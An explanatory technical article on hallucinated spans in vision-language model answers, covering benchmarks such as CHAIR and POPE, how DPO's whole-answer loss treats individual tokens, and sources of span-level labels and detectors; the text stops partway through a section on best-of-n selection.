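# Finding Hallucinated Spans in Vision-Language Model Answers and Training Against Them

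## What a hallucinated span is and how whole-response training treats it

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and scans, and describe what is in front of them when they cannot see it. The answers often contain a few words that the image does not support, such as an object that is absent, a coat in the wrong colour, or two people in the wrong places. This is usually called hallucination. A hallucinated span is the run of consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) that contains the error.

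Developers commonly train against hallucination by taking two answers to the same prompt, marking one as better, and training the model to make that one more likely. This is whole-response training, because the label applies to the complete answer. Span-level training gives different signals to different parts of an answer, so that the correction applies to the incorrect words. It needs more detailed labels, and whether they are worth collecting depends partly on how a model writes an answer and how the standard loss uses a whole-answer label.

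### One token at a time

Most vision-language models join three parts, as Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors. A small interface, in the LLaVA family of open models a projection layer, maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model, usually much the largest part, then writes the answer. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the text so far; the system picks one token, appends it and repeats. Writing $x$ for the image and prompt together and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the tokens of the answer $y$, the probability of the whole answer is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

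$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. Each step depends on both the image and the preceding text, and when these favor different tokens, nothing in the procedure guarantees that the model will choose the one consistent with the image.

Take a photograph of a man in a white shirt who stands behind a table, with a plate of broccoli and a spoon on it. A model might write:

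> A man in a **blue** shirt stands **in front of** a table with a plate of broccoli and a **fork**.

"Fork" is a wrong object, "blue" a wrong attribute and "in front of" a wrong relation. Bai and colleagues distinguish the same three types, but they call the first "category" and include wrong counts and wrong actions under attributes. Five of the caption's twenty words are wrong. The caption also leaves out the spoon, but researchers in this area don't usually count omissions as hallucinations, and people mind them less than false statements.

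### Counting the errors

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, the oldest measure still in wide use. CHAIR maps the nouns of a caption to the 80 object categories of COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs, and checks them against the objects that annotators outlined or mentioned. CHAIRi is the share of object mentions that are wrong, and CHAIRs is the share of captions with at least one wrong object. In the example, the person, the table, the broccoli and the fork count as mentions, so CHAIRi is 1/4, and CHAIRs counts the caption as hallucinated. The blue shirt and the wrong preposition don't affect either score, because CHAIR only covers objects.

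Both numbers depend heavily on how much the model writes. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) first prompted models for a short caption, then for a brief description. With the second prompt, captions from mPLUG-Owl, an early open model, nearly tripled in length, and its CHAIRs rose from 25.4 to 76.8 percent. Researchers now usually ask for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens, as in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), and one hallucinated object anywhere makes the whole caption count as hallucinated. CHAIR scores are therefore hard to compare between papers that use different prompts or length limits.

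A model can also lower its CHAIR scores by mentioning less, so careful evaluations also report coverage, the share of objects in the image that the answer mentions. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) calls this recall and reports it alongside CHAIR. The *AMBER* benchmark (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls it Cover and computes it on 1,004 images with human annotations. If the annotators had listed the man, shirt, table, plate, broccoli and spoon, the example caption would cover five of six. AMBER's hallucination rate, Hal, is the share of answers with at least one wrong object, and it should be read alongside Cover. On AMBER, a smaller share of GPT-4V's object mentions were wrong than Qwen-VL's (4.6 against 5.5 percent), but GPT-4V still had the higher hallucination rate (30.7 against 23.6), presumably because it covered far more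 of each image (67.1 against 49.4). AMBER also includes yes/no questions on existence, attributes and relations.

Li and colleagues introduced POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about objects, such as whether there is a car in the image. Half of the questions are about absent objects, which are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or (in the "adversarial" setting) from the objects that most often appear with those in the image. Scores are accuracy and F1, which combines precision and recall. The even split between present and absent objects matters because LLaVA answered yes to about 95 percent of the questions in the random set. POPE answers are effectively one word, so the scores are evidence about recognition but only indirect evidence about long answers.

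*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open questions of eight types. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6 against a human answer and a list of the image's contents, and an answer rated below 3 counts as containing a hallucination. Each answer moves the hallucination rate by about one percentage point, so gaps of a few points between models are well within noise. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score high.

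### Why a fork

The fork example comes from a real case reported by Rohrbach and colleagues, in which a captioning model described a plate of food with broccoli and a fork, though there was no fork. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding text alone. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The text model's top prediction for the last word was "fork". Across the captioning systems they tested, those that hallucinated more also made errors closer to those of the text-only model.

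Those systems date from 2018, before large language models, but the pattern carried over. Li and colleagues found that roughly half of the objects hallucinated by four vision-language models were among COCO's ten most frequent. In images with a dining table, between 56 and 66 percent of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with one. Some of this concentration would arise anyway, since models mention common objects more often, whether or not they are present. The pattern is still visible in individual cases, such as one in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment* (Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2024), where LLaVA-1.5 reported a toothpick in a picture of a knife, a spoon and a fork but missed the Lego that was there.

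More recent tests control for how common an object is. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) pairs each image with an object that is present, an absent object picked at random, and an absent object that co-occurrence statistics make likely. Models were accurate on the first two and worse on the third. *HII-DPO* (2026) edits a salient object out of the image and asks the model for a description. The remaining scene can lead the model to mention the object even though it is no longer visible.

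This leaves open where the failure happens. The encoder might miss the object's absence, or that information might reach the language model and be overridden by its expectations. *NoLan* (2026) tests LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder alone on POPE questions that the full model got wrong, and finds that the encoder's output still distinguishes present from absent objects with high accuracy. The test used the random questions, which are the easiest, so it doesn't rule out encoder errors on small or ambiguous objects. Bai and colleagues list weak encoders among the causes, along with the language prior (for example, describing a red banana as yellow) and the tendency of attention to shift from the image to the model's own text as the answer grows.

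*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers more direct evidence from inside the network. It uses activation patching, which replaces internal activations to find which components change the answer. In five models, this method identified one set of components that grounds the answer in the image and another that drives hallucination. Suppressing the second set cut object hallucination by up to 76 percent and lowered accuracy by at most two points. If that result holds up, a good share of these errors can be removed without improving the model's vision, and it makes sense to try to train against them at the words where they occur.

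### The whole-response loss

Sun and colleagues brought reinforcement learning from human feedback to vision-language models. Crowdworkers compared pairs of answers and picked the one with fewer hallucinations, at a cost of about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons. A reward model learned to predict their choices by giving each answer a single score, and reinforcement learning then raised that score. The crowdworkers' choices don't record which claims in an answer are false. In one worked example they were given, two answers describe a busy street. One invents a man with an umbrella, but it is still the correct choice because the other makes two false claims, so the invented man enters the data as part of the better answer.

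Their results on MMHal-Bench were mixed, which the average rating alone does not show. With this training, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers became more informative and their average rating rose from 1.76 to 2.05, but the hallucination rate went from 67 to 68 percent.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches the same kind of goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, build the loss from the shift in an answer's log-probability relative to a reference model:

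$$\Delta_\theta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The loss compares this shift for the two answers in a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each preference pair in the training data consists of a prompt $x$ (here with its image), a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those pairs. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes drifting away from the reference model.

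The form of the loss follows from a short argument. Suppose the aim is to maximise a reward $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best possible model then gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

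$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on }x$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options, a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The extra term is the same for both answers, so it cancels, leaving the expression inside the loss. The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ therefore acts as an implicit reward. This reward applies to a complete answer because the data contain only preferences between complete answers.

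### One scalar for every token

What the loss does to individual words comes out in its gradient. For a single pair, with the log-probability of each answer written as its sum over tokens, Rafailov and colleagues' gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,s\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\right]$$

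$$s=\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$$

The factor $s$ is one number for the pair and does not depend on the position $t$. At the first training step the model equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and $s$ is 0.5. Once the preferred answer's implicit reward is higher by 2, $s$ has dropped to about 0.12, so pairs that the model already orders correctly have little further influence.

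Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes down the log-probability of every token in the rejected answer with the same coefficient, $\beta s$, including "fork", "table" and "broccoli". If a rejected answer has 100 tokens and three of them are wrong, training also pushes down the 97 correct ones. It pushes up every token in the preferred answer with the same coefficient, so a hallucinated "umbrella" there becomes more likely too.

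Tokens with equal coefficients can still contribute unequally to the gradient. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) note in *GAW-PO* that the gradient of a token's log-probability, with respect to the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, has a total size of $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. Tokens the model was sure of therefore contribute little. Suppose the three wrong tokens each had probability 0.3. If the 97 correct ones each had probability 0.9, they would account for about four fifths of the summed gradient size (19.4 against 4.2). At probability 0.99, they would account for less than a third (1.9 against 4.2). Real captions probably mix more and less predictable tokens, since context can nearly determine a noun but leave many acceptable ways to begin the next clause. The gradients from text that the two answers share also partly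 cancel, which matters most when the answers are nearly identical.

The loss can also fall while both answers become less likely, because it depends only on the gap between them. Dutulescu and colleagues cite several studies in which the probability of the preferred answer went down during DPO training.

Training on many thousands of pairs lets DPO do some of the localising through averaging, but slowly and with noise. "Table" turns up in preferred and rejected answers alike, whereas an invented fork should turn up mostly in rejected ones, so the pushes on words that aren't hallucinated should average out. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, build on an earlier result that DPO implicitly learns a reward for each token, $\beta$ times the log-ratio at that position, even though the labels don't mark individual tokens. But they also found that the tokens with the largest such rewards change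 considerably between early and late training, and they cite work in which punctuation and line breaks came out as disproportionately important.

When Dutulescu and colleagues reduced the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients aligned with the preferred answers, their 7-billion-parameter text model gained a modest 0.97 points over ordinary DPO, averaged over 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. The difference was larger at low $\beta$, which lets the model drift further from its reference. Ordinary DPO deteriorated sharply there, while the reweighted version kept improving. Neither of these two studies involved images.

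### Can the error be pinned to words?

Sarkar and colleagues argue for treating hallucination differently from other training targets because it can usually be traced to specific words or phrases, such as the toothpick, while it is hard to say which word makes an answer helpful or unhelpful. They consider a loss over the whole sequence a coarse and noisy signal for such a local problem, and they say it also pulls the model away from its earlier general abilities.

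Earlier text-only work gives this contrast some support. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark the faulty spans in long answers to factual questions. The annotators could mark irrelevant passages and false statements where they occurred, but had to record missing information against the answer as a whole.

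The same study shows the limits of this claim. Annotators seldom agreed on where an error began and ended, although they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false statement. In the broccoli caption, too, one could fix "in front of" either by changing the preposition or by swapping the man and the table. Some hallucinations cannot be fixed with a local edit. One MMHal-Bench question is about the gender of a motorcycle's rider, but nobody is riding the motorcycle. LLaVA answered that the rider was a woman, and changing "woman" to "man" would not correct the answer. The claim is safer for phrases and clauses than for single words, and it is weakest when the question contains a false premise.

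Wu and colleagues then trained with their finer signal, giving a reward after each segment of an answer instead of the usual single reward at the end. When they trained GPT-2 to produce less toxic text, rewards after every sentence lowered its toxicity score from 0.192 to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for a single reward, and kept the text more fluent. In the same year, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared labels on each step of a mathematical solution with labels on the whole solution. Both kinds of label show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, but only step labels show where it is. Reward models trained on step labels were better at picking correct solutions out of many candidates, including in smaller experiments where both kinds of model had identical data. Lightman and colleagues did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so their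 result is about detecting errors and leaves open whether a model would make fewer of them after such training.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) has since weakened the case for step-level labels a little. It proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible answers, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. If those assumptions hold, any practical advantage of finer labels probably comes from the algorithms, which could improve. Polynomial factors can still be large when an answer is hundreds of tokens long, and every label costs money. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) had already applied finer labels to images in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, using M-HalDetect, a dataset of descriptions with labels on parts of sentences.

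## Where the labels for wrong spans come from

Training a model against its wrong words requires finding them first. Researchers have paid people to mark them, used a stronger model, run object detectors, looked objects up in a prepared table, and written the errors themselves. None of these methods finds every wrong word, and they differ considerably in cost, how often they are mistaken, and which kinds of error they always miss.

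A label can be mistaken in two ways. If a wrong span passes as correct, training leaves the error alone or, when the span is part of a preferred answer, reinforces it. If a correct span counts as wrong, training discourages a true statement, and with enough of these false alarms the model will probably learn to mention less. The broccoli caption from the previous section, with its three errors in bold, is a useful test case:

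> A man in a **blue** shirt stands **in front of** a table with a plate of broccoli and a **fork**.

### People who mark and people who rewrite

For M-HalDetect, Gunjal and colleagues took 4,000 images from COCO's 2014 validation split. They avoided the training split because models have often been trained on it and might repeat memorised captions. InstructBLIP, an open vision-language model from 2023, generated four descriptions of each image, sampled at random so that they would differ. The first prompts came from a dataset used to train InstructBLIP, and the answers were too alike, so Gunjal and colleagues added their own prompts. They set aside 3,200 of the resulting 16,000 descriptions for validation.

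Ten annotators divided the descriptions into segments and put each segment in one of four classes. To qualify, they had to score at least 85 percent on example tasks. A segment is *accurate* if its objects are in the image and their descriptions and relationships are right. It is *inaccurate* if an object is absent or wrongly described. Subjective remarks that nobody can check against the image, such as one about the vibrancy of urban life, are *analysis*, but implausible ones count as inaccurate. Annotators used *unsure* only as a last resort. A single sentence can contain segments of several classes.

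When a sentence had too many segments to mark, annotators could leave a few words unmarked, and every unmarked word counts as accurate. They mostly skipped punctuation, connecting words and openings like "The image features", which are harmless to count as accurate. In the sample caption, an annotator should mark "blue", "in front of" and "fork" as inaccurate. But these are three short errors separated by correct text, so this is the kind of sentence where the rule permits omissions, and a skipped "blue" would be labeled accurate. The labels in this dataset therefore probably miss errors more often than they mark correct words as wrong.

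It is also unclear whether the second error is "in front of" or "in front of a table", and annotators in the text-only study by Wu and colleagues seldom agreed on such boundaries. Gunjal and colleagues avoid this problem in part of their work by labelling whole sentences, counting a sentence as inaccurate if any segment in it is marked inaccurate or unsure. They expected this to add little noise because they found few sentences that were only partly inaccurate. If so, the finer labels add less information than one might expect from their format, at least for InstructBLIP's descriptions.

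Marking "blue" as wrong doesn't record that the shirt is white. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked annotators to correct the wrong segments directly, which would turn the sample caption into this:

> A man in a **white** shirt stands **behind** a table with a plate of broccoli and a **spoon**.

Comparing the original and corrected answers word by word shows where each error is and what replaced it, since the rest of the text is identical. To explain why they chose this format over the usual ranking of two answers, Yu and colleagues describe the difference between a better and a worse answer as the sum of the desired behaviour, shallow features that happen to go with it (such as the use of certain words), and random variation in phrasing. Two separately written answers differ in all three, so a model needs many examples to learn which difference matters. A corrected answer differs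 from the original mainly in the desired behaviour. Annotators also found it hard to rank long answers that each had their own strengths and mistakes. Even a clear ranking might not reveal the right answer, for example when both answers misread the time on a clock.

The dataset is small, with 1,400 prompts and answers from Muffin, an open vision-language model. The answers average 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, which makes about 3,700 corrections. Wrong objects account for 41.2 percent of them, positions for 20.3, numbers for 16.5, attributes for 10.0 and actions for 5.3, with the remainder miscellaneous. A method that only checks whether objects are present would therefore miss more than half of what people corrected. This is only a rough guide to what such a method would miss elsewhere, because the shares come from one model and one mix of prompts.

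Human annotation is the most expensive option. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of 16,000 human-made preference pairs at $4,800, with each pair taking more than 20 seconds. That is 30 cents a pair, which is what Sun and colleagues paid crowdworkers just to choose between two answers. Checking a 64-word answer against an image and rewriting two or three segments must take much longer than 20 seconds, so data like RLHF-V's probably costs several times more.

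### A stronger model as the judge

By the same estimate, annotating 16,000 pairs with GPT-4V, the 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images, costs $1,600. Xiao and colleagues used GPT-4V and GPT-4 to label answers sentence by sentence. GPT-4V checked answers to reasoning questions against the image. GPT-4 checked detailed descriptions against the annotations in Visual Genome, a dataset in which people listed the objects, attributes and relations in each picture. For each hallucinated sentence, the model recorded the type of error (object, attribute or relationship), its severity and the reasons for both decisions. Severity runs from 1, for a minor detail, to 3, for an error or invention that changes a viewer's understanding of the scene.

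The sample caption would get one label for the whole sentence, hallucinated, perhaps with a severity of 2. The written reason might mention the shirt and the fork, but the label doesn't mark a position within the sentence, so it covers "man", "table" and "broccoli" as well as "fork". The severity score does let training treat a fork that should be a spoon as less serious than an invented person, a distinction that neither human dataset makes.

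The judge's accuracy is a bigger concern. Xiao and colleagues tested GPT-4V on a set they had labelled by hand, with two worked examples in its prompt. It found 98.7 percent of the hallucinated segments, but only 59.7 percent of the segments it flagged were hallucinated, and its overall accuracy was 63.3 percent. These figures imply that about 54 percent of the segments were hallucinated and that GPT-4V also flagged nearly four in five of the correct ones. Flagging every segment would have been 54 percent accurate. Training on such labels would penalise a model for a lot of correct text.

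GPT-4V did much better on another test, MHaluBench, where it judged 80.8 percent of segments correctly when its prompt included a self-check. Judges have improved a lot since 2023, so neither figure is a good guide to current ones. Still, the 17-point gap for the same model is a reason to test a judge on the kind of text it will label, with the prompt it will use.

A judge that works from written annotations can also mistake something in the photograph for a hallucination if the annotations omit it. Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on MMHal-Bench because the benchmark's annotations were incomplete, so they had people do it instead. Visual Genome's annotation lists are long, but they are also incomplete.

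Xiao and colleagues trained an open model on the judge's labels and used it to produce the rest of the data, which cut the cost of 16,000 pairs further, to $600.

### Two detectors that have to agree

An object detector is a vision model that finds and outlines objects in an image. Newer "open-vocabulary" detectors accept any noun as a query, so they can check for any object a caption mentions. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SENTINEL, in which the model being trained writes several candidates for the next sentence of a description. A parser breaks each candidate into triples such as (man, stand in front of, table) and (shirt, is, blue), and a filter keeps only the nouns that name concrete things. Two detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO World, then look for each of these objects in the image.

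SENTINEL labels an object factual if both detectors find it, hallucinated if neither does, and uncertain if only one does. It ignores uncertain objects. A sentence with a hallucinated object becomes a negative example, and one with only factual objects can become a positive example.

Peng and colleagues tested how much this agreement rule matters by training LLaVA-1.5 7B with different versions of the rule. They measured the results on Object HalBench, a CHAIR-style test that uses eight prompts for detailed descriptions. Before this training, 52.7 percent of the model's descriptions contained a hallucinated object.

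| Labels used in training | Descriptions with a hallucinated object (%) |
|---|---|
| *One detector or two* | |
| OmDet alone | 19.3 |
| Grounding DINO alone | 14.3 |
| YOLO World alone | 12.3 |
| Grounding DINO and YOLO World together | 6.6 |
| *Treatment of uncertain objects* | |
| Counted as factual | 10.3 |
| Counted as hallucinated | 8.3 |
| Ignored | 4.3 |

The two halves of the table come from separate experiments, which is presumably why the combination of detectors gives 6.6 in one and 4.3 in the other. OmDet did worst, and Peng and colleagues noticed that it often reported objects that weren't there. The lower half is the most direct evidence on the two ways a label can be mistaken. Compared with leaving doubtful objects unlabeled, treating them as factual more than doubled the remaining hallucination rate, and treating them as hallucinated nearly doubled it. Agreement between detectors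 doesn't guarantee a correct label, since two detectors that share a weakness, for example on small or half-hidden objects, will make the same mistake.

In the sample caption, the detectors would check the man, shirt, table, plate, broccoli and fork. If neither finds a fork, the whole sentence counts as hallucinated. If one of them mistakes the spoon for a fork, the fork is uncertain and gets no label. The detectors don't check the shirt's colour or the man's position, because the check doesn't use the parser's output on attributes and relations. If the model had written "spoon" instead of "fork", the caption could have served as a positive example even with its blue shirt and wrong preposition.

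Despite this blind spot, the model's F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions rose after training by 3.6 points for attributes and 2.9 for relations, compared with 6.3 for the existence of objects. Learning to check objects against the image seems to have partly carried over to other details, though the effect might be smaller in free descriptions than in yes/no answers.

Peng and colleagues produced the labels without human annotators or a commercial model. They used about 4,000 images, without any of the images' annotations, and obtained 8,600 training pairs for the 7-billion-parameter model.

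### Invented errors and the model's own

Researchers can also start from a correct answer and introduce the errors themselves, so they know exactly which words are wrong. Sarkar and colleagues did this for HALVA, their name for models trained with their phrase-level loss. They replaced true phrases in correct descriptions with false ones and kept the rest of each sentence. In their example, a skateboarder's white shirt becomes a black dress and skateboarding becomes rollerblading. Some replacements come from statistics on which things appear together in a large annotated dataset, and others from a language model asked for plausible candidates. The full set has 21,500 examples, including a small number of yes/no questions with the right answer inverted.

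The replacement must name something absent from the image, or the label will be wrong. Suppose the correct caption says that the man has a plate of broccoli in front of him, and the procedure swaps "plate" for "spoon" because the two often appear together. If there is also a spoon on the table, the phrase labelled as hallucinated is true. A complete list of the image's contents would prevent this error, but if such lists were available, the labelling problem would already be mostly solved.

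Synthetic data also never labels the sentence that the model wrote. For the sample photograph, HALVA's procedure would start with the white shirt and the spoon and might produce a black shirt and a knife, but the model may not be inclined to write "black" or "knife". Because a preference loss works with log-probabilities, training can lower it considerably by making an improbable word even less probable, with almost no effect on what the model writes. Models tend to hallucinate objects that often appear alongside the true ones, so choosing those as replacements is a sensible way to reduce the problem, but it is still a guess about any particular model.

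In *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) took the wrong words from the model's own predictions instead of guessing them. They started with detailed video captions, human-checked or machine-written, from an existing dataset. For each caption, they collected the objects and actions it mentions and added synonyms and more general terms. They then had the frozen model caption the video with all of those words forbidden, using the most probable remaining word at each step. For a clip of a surfer, the resulting caption included a heap of sand. With "spoon" forbidden, a model given the sample photograph would quite likely write "fork".

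They compared these captions with false captions written by GPT-4o, using each set as negative examples in otherwise identical training. The model's own likely errors gave better results for both objects and actions, in descriptions of the whole video, its main object and its background. But adding the self-generated captions to a version of the method without any false captions raised the average F1 only from 37.0 to 37.9 for objects and from 29.9 to 30.0 for actions, so their advantage over GPT-4o's captions can't be large unless GPT-4o's captions lowered the scores. Unlike the preference losses common for images, the training objective pulls the internal features of a video towards those of its true caption and away from those of the false ones.

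Peng and colleagues tested a related question on images by asking GPT-4 to reword both sides of SENTINEL's training pairs, keeping the content but replacing the model's own style. The share of descriptions with a hallucinated object rose from 4.3 to 4.8 percent, and the score on MM-Vet, a test of general abilities, fell from 32.6 to 31.3. They attribute this to the new wording, which made both sentences less probable under the model and made the difference between them less clear. Text and errors from the model itself worked better in both experiments, but the effect is small enough that synthetic errors may still be worth using when they are convenient to get.

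Some methods combine inserted errors with the model's own. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) describes POVID as a method that inserts plausible errors into correct answers and also distorts the image, which brings out mistakes the model is already prone to.

### A list of what each image contains

All the labels so far belong to particular sentences, so they don't cover the new errors a model makes after training changes it. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DOPA, a dataset that labels the images instead. For each of 5,000 COCO training images, it records whether each of 160 kinds of object is present. A program can then check any new description of these images by looking up the objects it mentions, without another call to a judge.

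The explicit "absent" is the main difference from ordinary datasets, which usually list only what annotators noticed, so that a missing entry can mean either that the object isn't there or that nobody wrote it down. Long and colleagues built the table in four steps:

1. They collected the objects that the model to be trained, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mentions when it describes the images. GPT-5.5 grouped them into a draft list, which they edited by hand, keeping objects that come up often, are directly visible and don't overlap much in meaning. A list of 894 aliases maps synonyms and word forms to the 160 labels.
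2. Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open model, judged every combination of image and label, 800,000 in all. Its instructions forbade inferring an object from context and told it to answer "unsupported" whenever it was unsure.
3. They compared the results with objects the model had mentioned, looked for recurring problems such as heavily hidden objects, and wrote more exact instructions for individual labels. The judge considered easily confused objects, such as knives and forks, together in one prompt.
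4. For each label they checked 30 random images by hand. If they found an error, they revised the instructions, ran the judge again and drew 30 new images, until a sample contained no errors.

Thirty correct verdicts in a row are still compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with an error rate of nearly 10 percent. A label that gives wrong verdicts 5 percent of the time has about a 21 percent chance of passing any one round, and repeating the test gives it more opportunities to pass.

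Rare objects are the harder case. Of the 160 labels, 76 are present in fewer than 100 of the 5,000 images. If an object appears in 1 percent of the images, a random sample of 30 will contain no example of it about 74 percent of the time, so a judge that never recognised the object would usually pass. Because the judge had to answer "unsupported" when in doubt, the remaining errors are probably mostly objects wrongly recorded as absent. In training, these errors become false alarms that would teach the model to avoid mentioning rare objects it had seen correctly.

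For the sample caption, the table lists the shirt as present and the fork as absent, so the part of the sentence that mentions the fork counts as hallucinated. As with SENTINEL, the colour and the preposition are not checked. Objects outside the vocabulary are not checked either, whereas SENTINEL's detectors can look for any object that has a name.

Even so, the table covers many more objects than COCO's own labels. In descriptions sampled from the model, an average of 5.13 objects per description could be judged using the table, compared with 2.73 using COCO's labels. Long and colleagues divide each sentence into subsentences. About two thirds of these contained at least one object that could be judged using the table, compared with just under half using COCO's labels.

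To see whether the extra labels matter, they trained the same model twice with the same method, once with each set. On AMBER, whose annotations are independent of both, coverage rose from 64.0 percent before training to 66.1 with COCO's labels and 73.2 with DOPA's. The share of wrong object mentions hardly differed between the two, falling from 4.9 percent to 4.6 with COCO's labels and 4.8 with DOPA's. The denser labels therefore mainly helped the model mention more of what was in the image, which makes sense if sparse labels leave many true statements unrewarded.

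The table below compares the sources, with the video method on a separate row because it combines synthetic labels with the model's own tendencies.

| Source of labels | Unit | Cost | Errors covered | Are the errors the model's own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People marking segments (Gunjal and colleagues) | Segment of a sentence | Ten trained annotators for 16,000 descriptions | Objects, attributes, relations, implausible analysis | Yes for InstructBLIP, no for other models |
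| People rewriting segments (Yu and colleagues) | Segment and its correction | Highest per answer; 1,400 answers | All types, including numbers and actions | Yes for Muffin, no for other models |
| Stronger model as judge (Xiao and colleagues) | Sentence | About $1,600 for 16,000 pairs | Objects, attributes, relations | Yes |
| Two object detectors (Peng and colleagues) | Sentence | Computing time | Objects | Yes |
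| Swapped phrases (Sarkar and colleagues) | Phrase, with exact boundaries | Correct descriptions and language-model queries | Objects, attributes, actions, places | No |
| Captions with true words forbidden (Chang and colleagues) | Caption and the phrases in it | Detailed captions and computing time | Objects and actions | Partly; the model writes them under constraint |
| Presence table (Long and colleagues) | Part of a sentence | 800,000 judge queries and at least 4,800 manual checks, once | 160 kinds of object | Yes, including new errors that appear during training |

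## Training a model to detect wrong spans

A detector is a model that takes an image and an answer and estimates which parts of the answer are wrong. It extends the labels described so far to new answers and images, so researchers don't have to pay a person or a commercial model to check each answer. They can use its output to pick the best of several answers, to mark spans for a loss, or as a reward. But a detector reproduces the mistakes in its training labels and adds some of its own.

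### Turning a generator into a classifier

A model that writes about images has already learned to relate text to them, so it makes a good starting point. Gunjal and colleagues began with InstructBLIP, the model whose descriptions their annotators had marked, and converted it in four steps:

1. They replaced the output layer. In a generator, this layer turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The new layer turns the same vector into a score for each of two or three classes, such as accurate and inaccurate.
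2. They ran the image, the prompt and a finished description through the model in a single pass. The model writes nothing at this stage.
3. They put the label of each segment on its last token and masked every other position, so that only the labelled positions contribute to the loss.
4. They trained the new layer and the language model with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and left the rest of the model unchanged.

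For a description with $K$ segments, where segment $k$ ends at position $e_k$ and has the label $c_k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p\big(c_k\mid x,\,y_{\le e_k}\big)$$

The label goes on the last token because the language model processes text from left to right. The vector at each position can reflect only the tokens up to and including that position, so the last token's vector is the first that can reflect the whole segment.

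Gunjal and colleagues trained versions for whole sentences and for the annotators' shorter segments. The two-class versions count subjective analysis as accurate, and the three-class versions keep it separate. On the descriptions set aside for validation, they classified this share correctly:

| Unit | Two classes (%) | Three classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 79.2 | 71.4 |
| Segment | 83.9 | 77.2 |

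The segment figures look better, but they depend on boundaries that annotators marked in the validation data. A new answer arrives as plain text, and the model cannot determine where each segment ends. Gunjal and colleagues therefore could not use the segment model on new text, and they treat its figures as an upper bound. The boundaries may also reveal part of the correct classification, because a segment that ends in mid-sentence usually ends where the class changes. Classifying whole sentences avoids the need for annotated boundaries, because ordinary software can split a text into sentences.

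### Choosing the best of many answers

The sentence model can already reduce hallucination without any further training, through best-of-n selection. The generator samples $n$ answers to the same prompt, the detector scores them, and the user sees only the best one. Gunjal and colleagues scored an answer with $S$ sentences by

$$\text{score}(y)=-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\log p(\text{sentence } s \text{ is not hallucinated})$$

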